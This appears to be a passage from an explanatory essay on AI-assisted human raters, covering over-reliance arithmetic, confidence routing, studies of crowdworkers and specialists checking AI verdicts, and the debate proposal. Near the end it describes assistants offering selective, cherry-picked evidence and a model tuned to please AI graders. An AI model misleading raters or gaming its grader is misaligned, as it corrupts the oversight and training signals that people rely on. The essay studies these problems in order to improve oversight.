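The left side is what raters gain when the assistant is correct, and the right side is what they lose when it is mistaken, each weighted by how often that case occurs.

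Suppose that raters working alone judge 70% of claims about *Romeo and Juliet* correctly. When they see the assistant's verdicts, they judge 90% correctly if the assistant is right but only 40% if it is wrong. They gain 20 points or lose 30, so showing the verdicts raises their average accuracy only if the assistant is right more than 30/(20 + 30), or 60%, of the time. Their accuracy rises to 80% with an assistant that is right 80% of the time and falls to 65% with one that is right half the time. If a form of help doesn't make raters less accurate when the assistant is wrong, it can't lower their average accuracy, however bad the assistant is.

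Over-reliance is the loss $u_W - a_W$, or how much worse raters do with the assistant than they would alone when the assistant is wrong. Under-reliance is $1 - a_R$, the share of cases that raters still misjudge when the assistant is right. Other researchers often use simpler definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. But a person who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement with an AI is only a rough measure of reliance on it, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. The difference between the two definitions of over-reliance is large on hard claims. In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, raters who never saw the assistant's work still misjudged 38.5% of the difficult sentences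 that the assistant got wrong.

Bad advice can severely reduce people's accuracy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a study in which people trusted wrong AI answers. Access to the advice cut their accuracy from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%.

### Sending the unsure cases to people

The assistant that Jain and colleagues built was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It judged 87.7% of their 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. Raters who copied its verdicts would have become more accurate but added nothing to the result. The researchers therefore looked for sentences on which people did better than the assistant, using its consistency as a guide:

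1. The assistant checks the same sentence 50 times.
2. A program discards outputs that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average.
3. The most common verdict becomes the assistant's verdict. The share of outputs that agree with it becomes the assistant's confidence.
4. If the confidence is above 62%, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, people judge the sentence.

For example, if 20 of 33 outputs label a sentence accurate, the confidence is 61%, which is below the 62% threshold, so the sentence goes to people. This rule sent them 280 sentences. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Using the people's votes on these sentences and the assistant's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, significantly higher than the assistant's own 87.7%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same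 sentences, so the combined system might do slightly worse on new ones.

These figures imply that the assistant was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept. About 125 of its verdicts on those sentences would still be wrong and unchecked, slightly more than the roughly 111 wrong verdicts on the sentences that went to people. At the same rates, raters of a research report with 300 claims would need to check only about 44, but they would never see about 20 wrong verdicts among the other 256, because the assistant was confident in them.

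### Ten groups of raters

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people on the unsure sentences. They recruited ten separate groups, averaging about 72 people each, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. One group had no help. Another saw the assistant's search results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected as evidence, with links to their sources. Six more groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The researchers warned everyone who received help that the help could be misleading.

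| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The "about 45%" comes from applying the formula to the other figures in its row. The formula also reproduces the result for evidence:

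$$0.605 \times 79.3 + 0.395 \times 64.0 = 73.3$$

The separate figures for right and wrong cases combine to give an unaided accuracy of 67.4%, which agrees with the 67.3% in the paper's appendix but not with the 69.3% in one chart's caption. Evidence therefore seems to have raised accuracy by about six points, not the four that the caption implies.

Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts were nearly 15 points more accurate when the assistant was right and over 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and the remaining improvement of about 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. Showing evidence raised accuracy by less when the assistant was right, but didn't lower it when the assistant was wrong. It was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy.

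Search results without selected quotations had little effect (68.7%), so the assistant's choice of quotations seems to have been useful. A verdict with a confidence score but no evidence or reasoning significantly lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong. A verdict by itself also lowered it, but the drop could be due to chance. Raters over-relied on the assistant even when they saw confidence scores beside its verdicts. These scores should have made them wary, because the assistant was unsure about all 280 sentences and the display labelled even 65% as "low".

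Evidence might help the rater even when the assistant's verdict is wrong. Suppose the assistant checks the claim, in the summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, that Juliet dies of the potion. It finds a passage in which the Nurse cries that Juliet is dead and another, from the last act, in which Juliet wakes in the tomb. It gives too much weight to the Nurse and calls the claim accurate. A rater who sees only the passages can notice that Juliet wakes and reject the claim, but one who also sees the verdict and a fluent argument for it may not read the second passage carefully. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their result, because the searches and quotations behind a wrong verdict may still be sound. In the *Romeo and Juliet* example, however, the evidence would also have been misleading if the assistant had quoted only the mourners.

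The result for evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2.3% of the time. But the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 19% of the time. All the forms of help also made raters slower. Raters took longest with search results alone, possibly because they had no other help and read the results carefully.

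### Passages or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found that explanations can do more harm than source passages when the assistant is wrong. They took 200 claims, half of them false, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers, and gave 20 to each of 80 crowdworkers. Some saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program. Others saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was right 78% of the time.

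| What raters saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Overall, raters did almost equally well with passages and explanations, and explanations took them one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, raters who saw its explanation did worse than chance. More ratings would not fix this, because people who trust the same wrong explanation make the same mistake.

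Crowdworkers often wrote that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Many knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, ChatGPT called it false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx, New York.

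Si and colleagues found that giving raters the passages as well as the explanation didn't solve the problem. When ChatGPT was wrong, these raters were 43% accurate, which was not significantly different from the 35% for raters given only explanations, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim. Showing raters explanations for and against each claim reduced over-reliance but made them less accurate on claims where the single explanation had been right.

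On DeepMind's unsure sentences, raters who saw only evidence scored 3.5 points higher than raters who also saw reasoning and verdicts. That difference was not statistically significant, but explanations might do worse there than they did with ChatGPT because the assistant was right less often. In the study by Si and colleagues, raters with explanations scored 8 points higher than raters with passages when ChatGPT was right and 19 points lower when it was wrong. Explanations therefore give better results overall if the assistant is right more than 19/27, or about 70%, of the time, and ChatGPT was slightly above that level. The same calculation for DeepMind's raters gives a break-even point of about 74%, but their assistant was right on only 60.5% of the unsure sentences. These break-even points are rough, because raters' own accuracy also changes with the difficulty of the claims.

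Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. On the most confident cases, however, the assistant alone was more accurate than raters with any form of help. Verdicts therefore help raters most when the assistant is likely to be right, but the system would do better on most of those cases without a rater.

### Explanations and reading

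Evidence can help only if people read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdict and certainty on each of eight claims, with two source documents one click away. One group got no explanation, one got an explanation of the verdict, and one got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

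Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. Explaining why the AI was uncertain did not measurably reduce reliance on wrong verdicts, although participants liked having explanations. Participants read less when they had explanations. In the group without them, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them.

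Even these lower figures are much higher than those in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside pages. Putting the passage on the same screen as the claim probably gets more raters to read it. But raters can read a passage and still judge it poorly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants decided a document was credible because it contained statistics.

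*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that richer displays changed how often people followed an AI's advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI was right in about two-thirds of those. Such a display can raise accuracy by getting people to follow a good assistant more often, but it doesn't help them notice when the assistant is wrong.

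### Showing confidence after routing

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested routing with a much simpler assistant. Participants judged statements taken from Wikipedia and could search the web. The assistant, GPT-4o without web access, gave only a probability that each statement was true.

When people judged every statement, seeing this probability raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A simpler display with just three levels of probability did equally well. When the system accepted GPT-4o's confident verdicts and sent people only the rest, showing the probability made almost no difference to the system's overall accuracy (74.9% with it, 74.7% without), probably because the remaining probabilities were all fairly close to 50% and gave people little useful information.

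The participants' main problem was relying too little on GPT-4o. On statements that it rated below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied its rating. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Confident predictions also made people work less, with about 40% less time spent on a statement with a 100% probability than on one with 50%. An assistant can therefore reduce a rater's effort without getting the rater to follow it when it is right.

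### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues reran that condition with more ratings per sentence to see how evidence would affect the combined system. The majority vote of raters with evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 unsure sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier system with unaided votes. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the two-point difference may come from practice.

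A later round suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided raters now judged 74.1% of the unsure sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than raters with no help. The combined system's accuracy on all 1,918 sentences shows the same pattern:

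| Who judged the unsure sentences | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Raters without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Raters with the full output except confidence | not tested | 89.3% |
| Raters with the full output | not tested | 88.9% |

The rounds had different numbers of ratings per sentence, so small differences between the columns mean little. Within the later round, the evidence that had seemed to add two points added only 0.2 points.

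The formula suggests why help can become harmful as raters gain practice. As raters improve, they have less to gain from a correct assistant and more to lose by following a mistaken one. Suppose that practice raised unaided accuracy by 7 points on both kinds of sentence, while raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did no better than before. The assistant would then have to be right about 75% of the time, up from about 53%, for that help to improve their accuracy. Evidence may also never have helped as much as it first appeared to, since with nine comparisons some of the apparent benefit could be due to chance. We can't tell from the later round which explanation is right, but either way, developers should keep checking whether help still works for their current raters.

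Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them with or without the bonus. Unaided raters did better with the bonus on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), although their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher. Money may have more effect when people can choose whether to see advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the study behind The Next Web's report, participants asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers.

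All of Jain and colleagues' results come from one assistant and from crowdworkers judging single sentences. Specialists may use the same help differently. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, crowdworkers answered wrongly 75.5% of the time when the AI label they saw was wrong, compared with 66.0% for tutors, so expertise reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

Raters may also read less carefully by the two-hundredth sentence of a long output. Like links, routing by confidence starts from sentences in the output, so it can't find omissions.

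### Making the rater judge first

Another way to limit over-reliance, which Tufano and colleagues suggested for code reviews, is to show people the AI's work only after they have finished their own. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool that enforces this order. Once reviewers finish their evaluation, the tool displays it beside the AI's, along with the passages behind each AI judgment. The paper does not test whether this makes reviewers more accurate.

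The rule also makes it easier to measure how much raters rely on the assistant, because developers can see how often raters change a recorded answer after seeing the assistant's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, includes a version that shows advice only when the person's first answer differs from the AI's. This would give raters less to read, but it wouldn't catch any mistake that the rater and the assistant share.

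Earlier experiments found that people followed wrong advice less when they saw an explanation only after deciding for themselves. But *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that even when people decided first, over-reliance was about as high as with ordinary explanations if the explanation was a direct argument that the AI's choice was better than theirs. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at someone's actual answer is more persuasive. Asking the rater to decide first may therefore protect them less from wrong advice if the assistant can see and answer their reasons.

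Recent tests have found no clear advantage to showing people the AI's opinion before or after they form their own. In the randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI's opinion in one of these two orders. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, by 9.9 percentage points when the AI's opinion came first and 6.8 when it came second, but the difference between the two orders was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several ways of prompting people to think before they accept an AI's plan or draft. It found no significant differences between them in how often people doubted or corrected outputs that had no errors.

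A larger analysis suggests that people who have already judged a case are too reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. A firm first judgment thus seems to reduce over-reliance on the AI but increase under-reliance.

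Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and the system accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. In simulations using the recorded decisions, this method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

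Most of the improvement came from cases where the AI was right. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people changed their minds after seeing its advice. But the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Compared with advice, the method gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. The method did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. By these figures, it would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

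Using this method to produce training data would also hide some errors. If the first rater and the AI both accept a false claim, the system records it as correct and no one else checks it. These shared mistakes are likely to be systematic, so a reward model can learn them.

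## Whether the human adds accuracy to a stronger assistant

An assistant can make raters more accurate and still leave them less accurate than the assistant alone. In the study by Si and colleagues, for example, crowdworkers reached 74% accuracy with ChatGPT's explanations, while ChatGPT by itself reached 78%. A developer who wanted only correct verdicts would have done better without the crowdworkers. Complementarity is when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

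### What the rater has to contribute

Suppose an assistant judges 100 claims about *Romeo and Juliet* and gets 90 right, and a rater then has the final say. The rater can improve on the assistant only by correcting some of the 10 wrong verdicts, but can also overturn correct ones. For example, if the assistant rightly rejects the claim that Juliet dies of the potion, a rater who reads the Nurse's cry that Juliet is dead might mark the claim true. A rater who overturns five correct verdicts has to fix at least six wrong ones to be more accurate than the assistant.

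As before, *p* is how often the assistant is right, and $a_R$ and $a_W$ are the accuracy of assisted raters when it is right and when it is wrong. Raters with the final say beat the assistant when

$$(1-p)\,a_W > p\,(1-a_R)$$

Raters add accuracy only if they correct the assistant's mistakes in more cases than they spoil its correct verdicts. If they overturn 5% of correct verdicts, they have to fix more than 20% of the wrong ones when the assistant is right 80% of the time, more than 45% when it is right 90% of the time, and more than 95% when it is right 95% of the time. So the same raters can go from useful to harmful just because the assistant has improved. They need to know things the assistant gets wrong and when to stick to their own judgment.

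### The record of human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as an assisted rater does. The results below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the human-AI team did better.

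| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, then, people did better with AI help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Two experiments with the same design and an equally accurate AI had different results. In one, people were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, and people with the AI's help were 69% accurate. In the other, people were 81% accurate at identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. The AI was wrong 27% of the time, so to improve on its accuracy by 17 points, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes.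 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

This is bad news for raters whose assistant is stronger than they are. But results varied widely between experiments, all of which predate today's models. Current assistants are probably more accurate, which would make losses more common, but they can also lay out their evidence in ways that earlier systems could not. Explanations had no significant average effect in these experiments.

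A later reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), suggests why. Explanations were associated with better team performance when participants found out afterwards whether their answers were right, and with worse performance when they didn't. Raters of long outputs seldom get such feedback, because nobody has the right answers. Since the comparison is between different studies, something other than feedback may explain the difference in performance.

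People can also add accuracy by taking over some of the cases, as they did when Google DeepMind's system sent them the sentences its assistant was unsure about. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. The teams in those three did slightly better on average than their stronger member alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Specialists reviewing research agents

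The most encouraging result for assisted raters comes from the test by Huang and colleagues, in which specialists checked AI-written research reports. Each specialist wrote six research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set had 621 claims from 15 reports, in fields such as control theory and public health. At three reports each, that suggests only about five specialists took part.

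The claims included 143 hidden test claims, 120 of which contained planted errors. One error swapped two papers, crediting each with the other's finding. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such checks.

The specialists first judged every claim on their own, then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI agents, one after another. The first was a general-purpose search agent running on GPT-4.1. The second, which the researchers built for the purpose, read the whole report, searched for relevant documents and asked detailed follow-up questions about each one. The third was the same system running on GPT-5. The specialists did not know how good any of the agents were, and the researchers told them that both the agents' verdicts and their own could be wrong.

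| Stage | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing a specialist's work | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| After the first agent | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| After the second agent | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| After the third agent | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues also report who was right about the hidden claims before and after a review. The totals match the review of the first agent.

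| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after review | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

Adding up the rows gives an accuracy of about 61% for the specialists alone, 73% for the agent and 80% for the specialists after review. On 28.0% of the claims, the specialists were initially wrong and the agent was right. They accepted its correction in four out of five of these cases, or 22.4% of all claims. On another 16.1%, the specialists were initially right and the agent was wrong. It misled them in about one in six of these cases, or 2.8% of all claims.

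The specialists and the agent were complementary, since the specialists fixed the agent's mistakes on 19 claims (13.3%) and rejected its correct verdicts on only 8 (5.6%). If the claims were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time. Claims from the same report are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the 5% figure suggests.

When both the specialist and the agent were wrong, the specialist never ended up right. The method makes this almost inevitable, because a claim comes up for review only if the agent disagrees with the existing verdict. After the first review, those shared mistakes made up more than half of the remaining errors.

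### How far to trust the 90.9%

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained errors, so someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. That is higher than the scores of the specialists alone, the first agent alone and the specialists after their first review. The specialists' final score was only seven points higher.

The specialists weren't following that rule, since they ended up accepting 73% of the test set, leaving aside the claims with planted errors. But the mix of claims still affects what we can conclude from the score. The specialists' final answers were wrong on 13 hidden claims, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors, or 89%. Working alone, they were right on 87 hidden claims, so they caught at most 73% of the planted errors. Reviewing the agents' work therefore came with an improvement in finding errors. Whether it also made the specialists reject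 more true claims is much less clear, because the hidden set had only 23 true claims and all 13 of the final mistakes could have been among them.

Part of the gain could also come from specialists seeing the claims again, since the reviews added about 50% to the time they had originally spent. No comparison group rechecked its verdicts without an agent. Even just telling specialists to look again at the disputed claims might have helped, since when only one of the specialist and the first agent was right, it was the agent nearly two-thirds of the time. A fair test would give one group the agent's evidence and another group only the list of disputed claims.

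It is also hard to tell how much the specialists added to the strongest agent. The GPT-5 agent was 87.2% accurate on the full test set, but the 3.7-point difference from the specialists' 90.9% can't be taken as their contribution. The full set contains many claims that aren't hidden test claims, and the reference labels for those came from specialists who had just read that agent's arguments, which probably inflates its measured accuracy. The comparison that uses the same claims is the one with the weaker first agent.

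### Why the agents' reasons did not mislead the specialists

The specialists saw verdicts with reasons, the kind of help that had misled crowdworkers in earlier studies. Comparing the first review with the results from crowdworkers who saw ChatGPT's explanations shows where the two groups differed.

| | Crowdworkers with ChatGPT | Specialists with the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 78% | 73% |
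| People alone | 59% | 61% |
| People with the AI's verdict and reasons | 74% | 80% |
| Share of the AI's mistakes that people avoided | 35% | 49% |
| Share of the AI's correct verdicts that people rejected | 13% | 8% |

The specialists did better on both of the last two rows. However, on the claims that the agent got wrong, their accuracy fell from 59% when they worked alone to 49% after the review. They gained overall because their accuracy on the other claims rose from about 62% to 92%.

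The result of the first review can't be due to a stronger AI, because the agent was right slightly less often than ChatGPT had been (though on different claims). Stronger AI probably explains much of the later improvement, because the second and third agents found evidence that the first had missed.

Judging alone first may have protected the specialists, since they had already looked for their own evidence and could compare it with the agent's. But a first judgment can also make people stubborn. In the decisions that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while these specialists did so 80% of the time. The instructions may explain some of this difference, because the specialists had to decide which side had the better evidence, a more specific task than deciding whether to take advice.

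The last possible explanation is expertise. It didn't make the specialists accurate when they worked alone, but recognizing a good argument about a paper may take less time and luck than finding the paper. The advantage also seems narrow. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that experts became slower and less accurate when a report was only slightly outside their specialty, and that a second expert with a similarly small mismatch often deferred to the first. No experiment has varied these explanations one at a time, so any ranking of them would be speculative.

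### The case for leaving people out

If an assistant is right 95% of the time, few raters will meet the condition for improving on it. Raters are also more expensive. The GPT-4.1 version of Huang and colleagues' agent cost $1.16 per claim, while expert work on their 944 claims took more than 400 hours, or about $13 per claim at the study's average pay of $30 an hour.

A second AI may be able to do the reviewer's job. Huang and colleagues had their agents review each other's verdicts, and in every pairing the result was more accurate than the reviewed agent alone. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the reviewing. Some of what the specialists added may therefore have been a second opinion that another agent could also have given.

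Experts can also pass on their standards without rating every output. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, researchers interviewed experts about how they judged AI answers about the news, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted an AI judge until it applied them much as experts did. The judge's F1 scores against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. People still wrote the standards and reference labels, but the judge could then rate new answers without human ratings.

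When a human label and an assistant's verdict disagree, the human label is sometimes wrong. Huang and colleagues ran their agent on ExpertQA, an older collection of claims labelled by experts, and it disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with the agent on 28. A person who changed the agent's verdicts to match the original labels would have made the results less accurate.

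Whether an AI appears more accurate than people can depend on the choice of reference labels. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos from 1 to 5, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The reference labels were set by a researcher who had read the AI's comments, which may have favored the AI. Against those labels, the help reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the AI's own error was 0.55, so the experts seem to have made its scores worse. Against the experts' own unaided ratings, the AI's error was 0.85, about the same as a typical expert's.

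### The case for keeping them

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if they make different mistakes. For example, two copies of a model might both misread Romeo's line about using the poison at Juliet's grave. A rater who knows the play could catch the error, even if they make more mistakes than the model overall.

People can also sometimes notice when an AI judge is wrong. Dong and colleagues secretly changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points and counted 26 as valid planted errors. If one of those 26 scores and one correct score were picked at random, the experts would have agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts had been told to verify the scores, and the researchers had kept only errors that someone could confirm from the video, so subtler mistakes would be harder to catch.

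Dropping people also makes it easier for an answering model to succeed just by getting high ratings from another model. Mowshowitz (November 2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but an AI grader can't be the only check on whether a model is doing this. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that companies can't credibly grade their own products, however good their methods are. That supports using independent evaluators, who might themselves use AI judges.

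The strongest evidence for keeping people involved comes from judgments that can't be checked against a source. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and it treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

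The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so general improvements in AI evidently don't carry over reliably to this task.

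The models made some of their errors because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Developers might be able to fix a bias like this. Fable 5 already scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

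The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, so the human figure of 77% describes how well they do on pairs chosen for a clear preference. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes per proposal, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information for a considered opinion. More fundamentally, the labels record what researchers prefer. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research, so a model that was right to disagree with the researchers would have lost points.

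Models do much better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. After each experiment, the model could see whether its last idea had worked, which it can't learn from reading a proposal.

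Rating a long output involves judging both whether it is accurate and whether it gives readers what they want. A rater can check whether Romeo kills Tybalt against the play, and an AI rater may soon need no human help with this, if it needs any now. Whether a 116-word summary can leave out Rosaline depends on what readers want from a summary, so the reference label ultimately has to come from people.

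Huang and colleagues plan to have agents handle most future reviews of their collection of claims, with experts rechecking the collection once the agents have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. This saves a great deal of expert time, but a mistake that all the agents share changes no verdicts, so it doesn't trigger a recheck. Hidden test claims can reveal some of these mistakes, as long as people keep adding new kinds of error to them.

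## Selective evidence and assistants that argue opposite sides

An assistant can mislead a rater with selective evidence, which is a set of quotations that are genuine and relevant to a claim but give a false impression because of what the assistant left out. For example, to support the claim that Juliet dies of the potion, an assistant might quote a page of characters mourning her but leave out the scene where she wakes.

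Training can produce selective evidence even if nobody intends it. For example, WebGPT's training rewards cherry-picked references if raters find them convincing. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and quoted a source. The researchers expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

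### What one-sided evidence is worth

How much a supporting quotation should move a rater depends on how likely the assistant was to find one if the claim were false. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid E)}{P(\text{false}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{true})}{P(E\mid \text{false})}$$

where *E* is the event that the rater sees a supporting passage. Suppose that 60% of the relevant passages support a claim when it is true and 20% do when it is false. If a program picks one passage at random and it supports the claim, the odds that the claim is true triple. But if an assistant searches 30 independent passages for one that supports the claim, it will succeed 99.9% of the time even when the claim is false. The quotation then tells the rater almost nothing. Six quotations would be little better, because about six of the 30 passages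 would support a false claim on average.

A rater might also learn from what the assistant doesn't show. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom analyzed a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5. A seller whose product is a 5 will prove it. Buyers who see no proof then assume the quality is at most 4, so a seller whose product is a 4 does better by proving that too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only sellers with the worst product have no reason to disclose its quality. A skeptical buyer can therefore take silence as a sign of low quality.

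This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown. A rater who knows *Romeo and Juliet* would expect an assistant defending the potion claim to quote Juliet's last appearance, and would be suspicious if it quoted only the mourners. A rater who hasn't read the play wouldn't notice the omission, because they don't know that she appears again. They could still ask for the last passage in which Juliet speaks, which requires no knowledge of the plot. Such a request is harder to think of for a research report, because the rater may not know which studies exist. An omission is also weaker evidence against the claim if the assistant might have failed to find the passage.

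Raters who don't know the source probably can't rely on how convincing an argument sounds to judge whether it is true. In the conversations studied in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answers. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence offers little protection, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

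### Adding an opponent

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the job of finding the missing evidence to a second AI. Their game has five steps:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
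5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each AI is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something that experiments have to test in each setting.

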